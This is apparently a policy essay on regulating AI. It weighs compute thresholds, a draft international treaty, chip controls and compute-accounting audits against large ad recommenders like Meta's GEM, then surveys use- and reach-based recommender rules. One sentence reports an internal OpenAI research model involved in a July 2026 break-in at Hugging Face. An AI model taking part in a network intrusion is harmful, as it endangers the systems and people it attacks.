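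A ban on an activity, such as AI self-improvement, may not need a compute threshold. GEM, Meta's ad recommendation model, can't help to build its successor, so training it for another year isn't self-improvement, however much compute that takes. But a careless definition could still restrict work on GEM. Engineers commonly use software to choose a model's settings automatically, and many now ask AI agents to write training code. If Meta asked a language model to make GEM's training faster, a law that banned "using AI to develop AI" would forbid it, along with a great deal of everyday engineering.

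The danger McNerney is worried about arises only if the improved model can do the next round of improvement. A better definition would therefore limit the ban to using AI to develop models that can themselves do AI research. This would cover improving the language model that writes GEM's code, but not improving GEM itself, which can't do AI research.

Regulators would find such a ban harder to enforce than a compute threshold. They can't tell from a count of operations whether a person or an agent designed a training run, and most research now involves work by both.

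#### A draft international agreement

Lifland and colleagues hope SB 27 would buy time for a longer slowdown. One plan they link to is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict both large training runs and research that brings superintelligence closer.

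The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and put runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP under international oversight. It has no generality test, so these thresholds also cover narrow models. The table applies them to models discussed earlier, as if their developers retrained them under the treaty.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Default treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's largest HSTU model, one year | About 3 × 10^23 | Oversight |
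| Google's PLUM, one year of daily training | About 7.6 × 10^23 | Oversight |
| OpenOneRec, including the original Qwen3 | About 1.7 × 10^24 | Banned |
| Evo 2, a DNA model | About 2.2 × 10^24 | Banned |
| GEM, one month | About 5.1 × 10^24 | Banned |

GEM would reach the upper threshold in about six days. Even in the slowest case considered earlier, it would take only 15.

The draft would let the international body that runs the agreement make exceptions for larger runs in fields it considers safe, such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Advertising isn't among the examples, so Meta would have to ask for approval, and GEM would be illegal until it was granted. Under the AI Act, by contrast, GEM is free of the duties unless someone shows that it is general-purpose.

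The burden is on the developer because a treaty between rivals has to be easy to check, and inspectors can estimate compute more easily than they can agree on whether a foreign company's model is narrow. The threshold is low because a limit of 10^25 or 10^26 would allow increasingly capable models as training methods improved, the same weakness Lifland and colleagues find in SB 27. But a lower limit covers more commercial models, and the body granting exceptions would need enough staff to handle applications quickly. A list of approved fields that included narrow recommenders would spare it many of the simplest applications.

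#### The lawsuit against five developers

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the plaintiffs want a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced AI models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

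The reported demand uses the phrase "most advanced" without a numerical threshold and includes no exemption for narrow models. This matters for Meta because GEM is among the most advanced recommenders. But the plaintiffs' argument is about threats to humanity, and nobody has claimed that a click predictor poses one. If the court orders a halt, it will have to tell the defendants clearly what they may not do. It could borrow the foundation-model test from SB 53, which is already California law. GEM does not meet that test. Using only a compute figure would risk stopping work that the plaintiffs never complained about.

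### Limits on chips and data centers

Governments can also limit the hardware. Officials can count AI chips, only a few companies make the most advanced ones, and sellers can refuse to supply them. None of this requires trusting a developer's description of its model. But controls on chips and buildings take effect before anyone knows what the hardware will train. The 4,000 chips that need about two months to train GEM with 10^25 FLOP could train a language model with the same amount of compute in about one month, at 40 percent utilization.

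American export controls mainly depend on how powerful a chip is and who will use it. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extended them to remote access, because Chinese companies had been renting Nvidia chips in other countries without importing them. Advanced chips now need a license if they go into data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

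As described, the rule applies regardless of what the customer trains. If Kuaishou rented a large overseas cluster to rank ads, the cluster's owner would need a license, just as it would if a Chinese lab rented the cluster to train a language model. The word "significant" protects small customers. Kuaishou's deployed ad recommender has only 0.16 billion parameters, so a single model of that size should need little hardware. A license officer might also treat advertising more leniently, but companies could not plan on this because each decision would cover only one application.

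Older chip controls make one distinction by use. Since 2023, they have treated some less powerful chips more leniently if the maker didn't design or market them for data centers. This mostly helps people who buy graphics cards for games. Large recommenders don't benefit because they need data center chips.

Hardware limits can slow frontier work considerably. The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say that if the Chinese lab Moonshot loses all access to overseas chips, it expects its major releases to come a year or more apart, twice the present gap. Losing that access would also affect Chinese companies that rent these chips for search, translation or ads.

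Moratoria on data centers are even cruder. In December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on building data centers that power AI. A construction ban leaves existing data centers running, so their owners can still move chips from ads to frontier research. It also blocks companies that need a new data center for a harmless purpose. In time, the shortage would raise the price of computing for everyone. Wealthy frontier labs might then outbid hospitals and universities for the remaining capacity, so the ban could restrict other machine learning more than frontier development.

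A size threshold would help a little. If each of GEM's chips draws 2 kilowatts including cooling, the 4,000 chips in the main estimate need about 8 megawatts. A moratorium that applied only above 100 megawatts would exempt a dedicated 8-megawatt site. It wouldn't exempt a recommender that shares a very large data center with language models, as Meta's might.

Some supporters of slowing AI research don't want to stop data center construction. IFP, a think tank, describes a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. IFP recommends developing ways to verify such an agreement with China, and also ensuring that companies can build data centers in the United States. These goals are compatible if inspectors can determine what the data centers are used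 for.

### Checking what a cluster is training

Any limit that exempts ad ranking needs a way to confirm that a cluster is ranking ads. White writes in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that under SB 27, developers would publish monthly reports on their models and on how they divide compute between safety and progress, and independent evaluators would check these reports. But Lifland and colleagues note that the independent checks would begin only on 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap, and that the regulator would have no power to audit before then. Until the checks began, California would have to rely on each company's own classification of its work.

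#### Logging and classifying

Dean and Larsen propose a more detailed system, in which a company would keep a database accounting for all its compute, with an entry for every workload (a job or group of jobs on its chips). For a research workload, the entry would record the owner, the type of chips and hours used, the code and datasets, and any other jobs or AI agents the workload started. For a workload serving customers, it would record the model, the account, the amount of text processed, and whether the results were later used for training.

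The company would convert the hours on different chips into one unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100. People and AI classifiers would then sort the workloads into those that make AI more capable and those that don't, and estimate how much hardware was idle. Dean and Larsen's illustrative result for a company under no limits looks like this:

| Use | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% |
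| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with results used in training | 2% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

The 2 percent counts as capabilities work because it helps to train later models, which gives the 66 percent used above.

This example describes a company that mainly builds language models, and GEM fits its categories less neatly. Running GEM to rank ads counts as serving customers. Training it is research and development, so someone has to decide whether it belongs in the 64 percent or the 4 percent. Dean and Larsen define capabilities work as anything with a positive effect on capabilities, including "training more capable AIs". Taken literally, this definition covers training GEM, since more training makes it better at predicting clicks.

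They admit that a crisp definition is difficult, but argue that the exact line doesn't matter much as long as a company can't use exempt work to make its AI much more capable. By that test, a GEM training run should be exempt, because a better click predictor doesn't help to build a better language model. Some of the engineering around GEM might not be, because Meta wrote faster attention routines for it, and attention is also the central step in a language model. A careful rule would exempt training on clicks but examine experiments on software that both kinds of model could use.

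#### Evidence that a job is what the company says

An auditor can recognize an ad-ranking job fairly easily from the log. The dataset consists of ads, user histories and clicks, the code contains very large embedding tables, and the output is a few probabilities. An auditor who can see all three doesn't have to rely on the project's name. The auditor can also check whether the finished model is running in the ad system, since a company is unlikely to train a ranker for months and then not use it.

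Researchers have also tried to identify workloads without reading the code. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) published labelled monitoring records from a university cluster, such as each job's processor and memory use, so that others could train software to recognize what kind of model produced each record. GEM's table lookups and uneven user histories should leave some distinctive traces, but GEM also uses transformers, so it probably looks more like a language model than older recommenders did. University jobs are also far smaller than GEM or large language models, so results from such a cluster may not carry over. This kind of monitoring is better suited to choosing which jobs to inspect than to deciding which are legal.

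A stronger method is to repeat part of the training. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a copy of the model's parameters while the developer keeps a record of the data and settings. An inspector can then rerun a short stretch and check whether it leads from one saved copy to the next. If a run on click records reproduces GEM's parameters, the chips were training GEM. The inspector would need access to records of what people did on Facebook and Instagram, so for a recommender the rerun should happen on the company's own machines.

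#### Reporting and auditing

Under Dean and Larsen's proposal, the company would publish its shares of compute, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods and an estimate of its error. A third-party auditor would verify the disclosure. The disclosure would start as part of the safety framework that SB 53 already requires, and later move to a document that carries real liability for false statements, such as the company's financial reports.

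The speed of reporting matters if the state wants to prevent a run and not just find out about it. At GEM's estimated rate, a model takes 58 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, so a monthly report would arrive before it reached that threshold. A lab that trained a language model on 100,000 of the same chips at 40 percent utilization would reach it in about 31 hours. A monthly report could come too late for a run that short, so the developer would have to declare the run in advance.

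The public disclosure would also describe a random sample of projects that the company says don't advance capabilities, perhaps 30 of them, chosen in proportion to the compute they use. This works well for an AI lab but badly for a company like Meta. Suppose its AI lab uses 4 units of compute on such projects and its ad business uses 50 to train ranking models. On average, about 28 of the 30 descriptions would then be about ads, and only 2 would be about the lab, where a mistake is more likely to matter. The auditor should sample the lab and the ad business separately.

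The margin of error creates a similar difficulty. Dean and Larsen believe that thorough auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all the compute a company reports, it is 6 units for the lab with 100 units and 18 for the firm with 300. A cap that counts only AI-lab compute would allow the larger firm 20 units of frontier research, so the error would be almost as large as the allowance. Meta could reduce the error by running ads and language models on separate clusters and having the auditor report an error for each. Where the two share chips, the auditor would have to divide the chip-hours between them job by job.

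## Regulating recommender and advertising systems by use and reach

An auditor who confirms that a cluster is ranking ads can exempt it from a limit on frontier research, but the ads may still harm the people who see them. Lawmakers have mostly addressed such harms through rules based on how many people a service reaches, whether a company puts a system to a sensitive use, whether the audience includes children, or what function an algorithm performs, rather than on the amount of compute used.

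### Reach: the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts its heaviest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Facebook and Instagram are far above that. Because the threshold is based on user numbers, it applies regardless of which models the services run or how Meta trained them.

At least once a year, Meta must assess the risks each service poses to users' rights, elections, public health and the well-being of minors, among other things. Article 34 lists recommender systems and systems for selecting ads among the factors to examine, which brings GEM into the assessment. Meta must then reduce the risks it finds, for instance by changing how it ranks posts or ads, and pay for an independent audit every year. It must also assess the risks again before launching any feature likely to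 have a critical impact on them.

All but the smallest platforms must explain in their terms and conditions which criteria matter most in ranking, and why. They must label ads, name whoever paid for them, and give the main reasons each user is seeing them. They may not choose ads by profiling (using personal data to predict someone's interests or behavior) if they know the user is a minor or if the profiling uses sensitive data such as health or religion. Platforms with more than 45 million users must also keep a public archive of ads and offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, such as a feed that shows the newest posts first.

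The European Commission issued its first fine under the DSA in December 2025, fining X €120 million, partly for defects in its ad archive. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the Commission's preliminary finding in February 2026 that features such as TikTok's infinite scroll could put people into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false". The maximum fine is 6 percent of worldwide turnover, which would be about $11 billion if TikTok's parent company reached the $186 billion in sales it reportedly hoped for in 2025.

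In July the Commission made a similar finding about Instagram and Facebook. MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) lists personalized recommendation algorithms among the features at issue, and according to NL Times' *Addictive design* (2026), Meta must change key features or risk a fine in the billions. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, from 6 November, deals more with the ranking itself. The more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more TikTok recommends similar ones, which can be harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission objects to how TikTok assessed this risk and how it tried to reduce it.

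All three findings are preliminary, and the companies can contest them. The Commission opened its TikTok investigation in February 2024 and took two years to reach the first finding. At GEM's estimated rate, Meta could train a dozen models in that time, each using more than 10^25 FLOP.

The DSA also has gaps that faster enforcement wouldn't close. An advertising company could rank ads for thousands of small websites and reach most of Europe without any one of the sites having 45 million users. The option of a feed without profiling helps only people who find it and keep it switched on. In October 2025, a Dutch court ordered Meta to stop its apps from undoing that choice. Because the DSA deals with advertising in separate articles, someone who chooses the unprofiled feed may still see personalized ads. Such a feed also isn't always safer. In Guess and colleagues' Facebook experiment, the newest-first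 feed showed people more untrustworthy content.

### Use and effect: the AI Act's rules for systems

The AI Act's rules for systems apply to Meta's ad service even though GEM isn't a general-purpose model. Two of these rules, a ban on harmful manipulation and a list of high-risk uses, could matter for ads, but neither covers ordinary ad ranking.

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned two kinds of manipulative AI system. The first uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. It is banned only if it seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The second exploits people's age, disability, or social or economic situation in a way that distorts their behavior and is likely to cause significant harm.

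An ad for running shoes that appears because someone reads about marathons is nowhere near violating the ban. The Act's preamble states that common and legitimate advertising practices that comply with the law are not, in themselves, harmful manipulation. But if a ranker learns that people who are behind on their rent often click on ads for very expensive loans, and shows them these ads at the end of every month, it could be exploiting their economic situation. Meta couldn't defend itself just by showing that no engineer intended this, because the ban covers a system's effect as well as its objective.

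Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. There seems to be no published case against an ad ranker yet. A case would be hard to prove because the regulator would need evidence that the ranking distorted people's decisions, and the loan's price or the ad's wording might explain those decisions just as well.

The high-risk list covers uses such as credit scoring, school admissions and hiring. The entry on hiring includes systems intended "to place targeted job advertisements", so Meta's ad service could be high-risk when it chooses who sees a job ad. Selling shoes isn't on the list, even though the same models make the same kind of prediction for shoe ads. The Act exempts some listed systems if they pose no significant risk, but never if they profile people. The list also includes systems intended to influence how people vote, which could cover a service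 built to target political ads.

A provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, check its training data for bias, keep records and allow for human oversight. These duties are not yet in force because the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The rule also depends on what the provider intends the system for. Meta could argue that its service is intended for ads in general, but it asks advertisers to declare job ads, so it can hardly claim not to know about them.

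A 2022 US settlement shows more clearly how a regulator can measure such an effect. The Justice Department accused Meta of delivering housing ads in ways that discriminated by race and sex. Meta agreed to compare the people eligible to see a housing ad with the people who saw it, and to adjust its delivery to narrow the gap. If women make up 50 percent of the eligible audience but 35 percent of the viewers, the gap is 15 percentage points. A regulator can check that figure without knowing the model's size or design.

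### Audience: personalized feeds for minors

California's SB 976, a 2024 law, applies only when the user is a minor. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the law bars platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed", meaning one personalized from their past behavior, without a parent's verifiable consent. By default, personalization is off and the feed stops after an hour a day. From 2027, platforms must also assess whether each user is a minor. New York passed a similar law in 2024.

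Courts have let most of SB 976 stand so far. In September 2025, a federal appeals court allowed the feed rules to take effect but blocked a provision on hiding "like" counts (EPIC, *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice's Attack on California's Addictive Feed Regulation*). Meta, TikTok and YouTube then sued separately. Judge Davila refused to suspend the feed rules while the case went on (*Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026), and later in August he refused to suspend them during the companies' appeal (MLex, *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law*, 2026).

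The dispute is about the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In 2024 the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to allow as protected expression. Davila accepted that but considered personalization different. In his view, a platform makes a value judgment when it bans posts about self-harm, but only predicts what people will watch when it shows cat videos to those who already watch them. He called such a feed "merely a mirror" of users' own interests.

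That reasoning fits GEM even better than it fits a feed, since predicting responses is all GEM does. It is less secure for the many platforms that push down posts they consider harmful and then order the rest by predicted interest, because they could argue that their values are part of the ranking. Mackey (2026) raises a different objection in *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which has filed a brief in the appeal. He argues that teenagers have their own right to use recommendations to find what other people post, whatever rights the platforms have.

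A more basic limitation is that SB 976 may not cover ads from companies, because it applies to recommendations of media that other users create or share. If such ads are excluded, Meta could show a 15-year-old posts in chronological order while GEM continued to personalize the ads between them.

Other states have instead tried to limit minors' access or screen time, with mixed results in court. In February 2026, a federal judge temporarily blocked Virginia's default limit of one hour a day for under-16s (Kalau, 2026, *A federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement of Virginia's one-hour default limit*). But appeals courts have sided with Ohio, in a ruling that Masnick and Gellis criticize on Techdirt, and with Florida (Law360, *11th Circ. Says Fla. Can Enforce Social Media Teen Ban*).

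One Arkansas law would regulate effects directly by prohibiting algorithms that could "cause" a user to develop an eating disorder, buy drugs or become addicted to social media. MediaPost's *NetChoice To Court* (2026) covers the industry's challenge to it. California's rule is much easier to follow, because an engineer can switch off personalization for a 15-year-old but can't know in advance whether a ranking change might contribute to one person's eating disorder.

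### The two New Mexico cases

New Mexico has won two separate cases against Meta, and the one with the larger penalty has little to do with feeds. On 21 October 2026, a state judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading Facebook users about their privacy. *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (Schuettler, 2026) traces the case to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that bought data taken from about 87 million Facebook profiles and used it to target political ads. The jury found about 43.9 million violations of the state's consumer law. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation would have totaled $219 billion, but the judge reduced it to about $570 per violation. Meta plans to appeal.

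The other case concerns young people, and here the state did ask the court to change Meta's algorithms. In March 2026, a jury found 75,000 violations and set the penalty at $5,000 each, or $375 million. The total grew with the number of people affected, since the jurors had to count the people under 18 in New Mexico who used the platforms because Meta hadn't properly informed them of the risks, or who would have stayed away if it had.

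The judge, Bryan Biedscheid, then ruled in August that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance. New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) limits minors to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram, stops most notifications at night and during school hours, and hides "like" counts by default. It also orders Meta to pay $567 million toward prevention and treatment. The safeguards would apply only to children in New Mexico, according to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). They aren't in effect because the court has suspended the judgment, according to Rijo's *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (2026).

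Biedscheid accepted that recommendations can draw teenagers into harmful "rabbit holes", but he ordered no changes to the algorithms. He called the state's requests "vague and aspirational" and thought they would probably violate the First Amendment and Section 230, a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what others post. Restricting Meta alone could also have damaged its business unfairly, since TikTok and other rivals weren't part of the case. He thought legislators and government agencies should deal with features used across the industry, such as infinite scroll.

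Biedscheid and Davila lean in opposite directions on personalized feeds. Biedscheid put recommendations close to protected speech and "like" counts far from it, while courts in California have so far allowed the feed rules and blocked the rule on "like" counts. Higher courts may have to settle this. Until they do, a precise rule for the whole industry has a better chance than a request that one company make its algorithm safer.

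Consumer law can apply to an ad model of any size, but only when a company makes a misleading statement. If Meta had described the same practices accurately, New Mexico would have had a much weaker case. In *Your Speech Will Pay for New Mexico's $25 Billion Meta Penalty*, Inserra (2026), a critic at the Cato Institute, expects platforms to respond by promising less and removing more of what people post. If platforms do promise less, consumer law will protect users' safety less, because a company that makes no promises about its ads can't break them.

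### Function: China's recommendation rules

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, depend on what an algorithm does. They cover online services that use algorithms to personalize, rank, filter or generate content, or to make decisions such as assigning deliveries to drivers. Providers must tell users that they use these algorithms and publish the algorithms' basic principles and purpose. They must let users turn off personalized recommendations or choose a version that ignores their personal characteristics. Users must also be able to delete the labels that providers use to describe them. The rules also forbid algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending.

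In China, a provider whose service can influence public opinion or mobilize people must register its algorithm within ten working days of launch. It must submit the type of algorithm, its field of use and a report assessing its own risks. The Cyberspace Administration of China published the first 30 entries in August 2022, including those for the shopping site Taobao and for Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. In late 2024 the agency began a campaign against manipulated rankings, unfair prices set by algorithms and feeds that narrow what people see.

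This approach gives officials an inventory of algorithms, which neither the EU nor the United States has. But the public entries are short, and outsiders can't tell from them whether a recommender is harmful. The rules cap fines at 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), although other laws allow larger ones. They also require providers to promote "mainstream values", so the powers that protect users also help the government control what users read. A democracy could copy the register and the off switch without that requirement.

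### The same ad ranker at 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP

Suppose Meta ranks ads with a model trained with 10^22 FLOP, then replaces it with one trained with 10^25 FLOP. GEM's chips could perform the smaller training run in about an hour and a half. The table shows which duties apply to each version, and to a language model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP that its developer sells to businesses for writing software.

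| Rule | What triggers it | Ad ranker, at 10^22 or 10^25 | Language model with no feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | 45 million monthly EU users of the service | Full duties on Facebook and Instagram | None |
| AI Act, manipulation ban | Distorted behavior and likely serious harm | Only if the ads do this | Only if the product does this |
| AI Act, high-risk list | A listed use | Job ads, once in force | Only if intended for a listed use |
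| SB 976, California | A personalized feed for minors | Unclear for ads | None |
| New Mexico's consumer law | Misleading statements | If Meta misleads users | If the developer misleads customers |
| China's 2022 rules | Ranking or generating content for users in China | Registration, if used there on a large platform | Possibly, if offered to the public there |

The thousandfold increase in compute changes none of the ad ranker's entries, but a change in reach does. A marketplace with 2 million EU users would not have to do a yearly risk assessment if it ran the 10^25 model, while Meta has to do one for Instagram with the 10^22 model.

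More compute could still lead to a duty indirectly. Xiong and colleagues found that even a small improvement in prediction can noticeably increase conversions, so the larger model might increase sales, including sales of things people later regret buying. Meta might then need a new DSA assessment before launching the model. But Meta would need the same assessment if better data had the same effect without extra compute.

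### What these rules miss in a frontier model

Suppose the language model in the table is also very good at finding flaws in other companies' software. It has no feed, ads or young users, so most of the rules don't apply. The remaining rules would require its developer to avoid manipulating or misleading people, but they wouldn't require the developer to find out whether the model can break into a computer network or to protect its parameters from theft.

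A threshold of 45 million users, or even of one member of the public, would not have covered the internal OpenAI research model involved in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The AI Act's general-purpose rules and the American frontier laws are meant to cover such models.

Turning the model into a public chatbot would add a few duties. For example, the New Mexico order requires Meta to stop its chatbots from having romantic or sexualized conversations with minors, and a chatbot with a popular search function could count as a very large search engine under the DSA. These duties are worthwhile, but they concern the chatbot's effects on its users. They don't address a user who

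 employs it to harm others, for instance by attacking a hospital, which could happen even if the chatbot had only one user.

### Whether large recommenders should report their compute

Meta could easily report GEM's training compute, which outsiders can only estimate roughly. Annual reports would show a regulator when a company was investing heavily in predicting behavior, perhaps months before the effects reached users. If the reports also had to state whether a model reused parameters from a language model, the regulator would know which recommenders might need a test of their general abilities. If SB 27 passes, the figures would also help California check how a company divides its chips between ads and frontier research. Under Heim and Koessler's rule of thumb, a crude measure is acceptable when the consequence is as light as a reporting requirement.

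Training compute would be a poor measure of harm. Kuaishou raised its ad revenue with no extra training by letting its recommender consider more candidate ads, and a report on training compute would not have included this change. A regulator with a small staff might also spend its time on the largest models and neglect a small one that shows loan ads to people who can't pay their rent.

Compute reporting is therefore worth adding only as a line in the risk assessments that platforms with more than 45 million users already write, and it should trigger no further duties. Companies test ranking changes on live traffic before adopting them, so they could also report in these assessments how each major change affected sales of loans, gambling and diet products, and how the results differed for young people. If a regulator can get only one of the two, it should ask for the test results, because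 they would show a harmful change whether it came from more compute, new data or a different setting.
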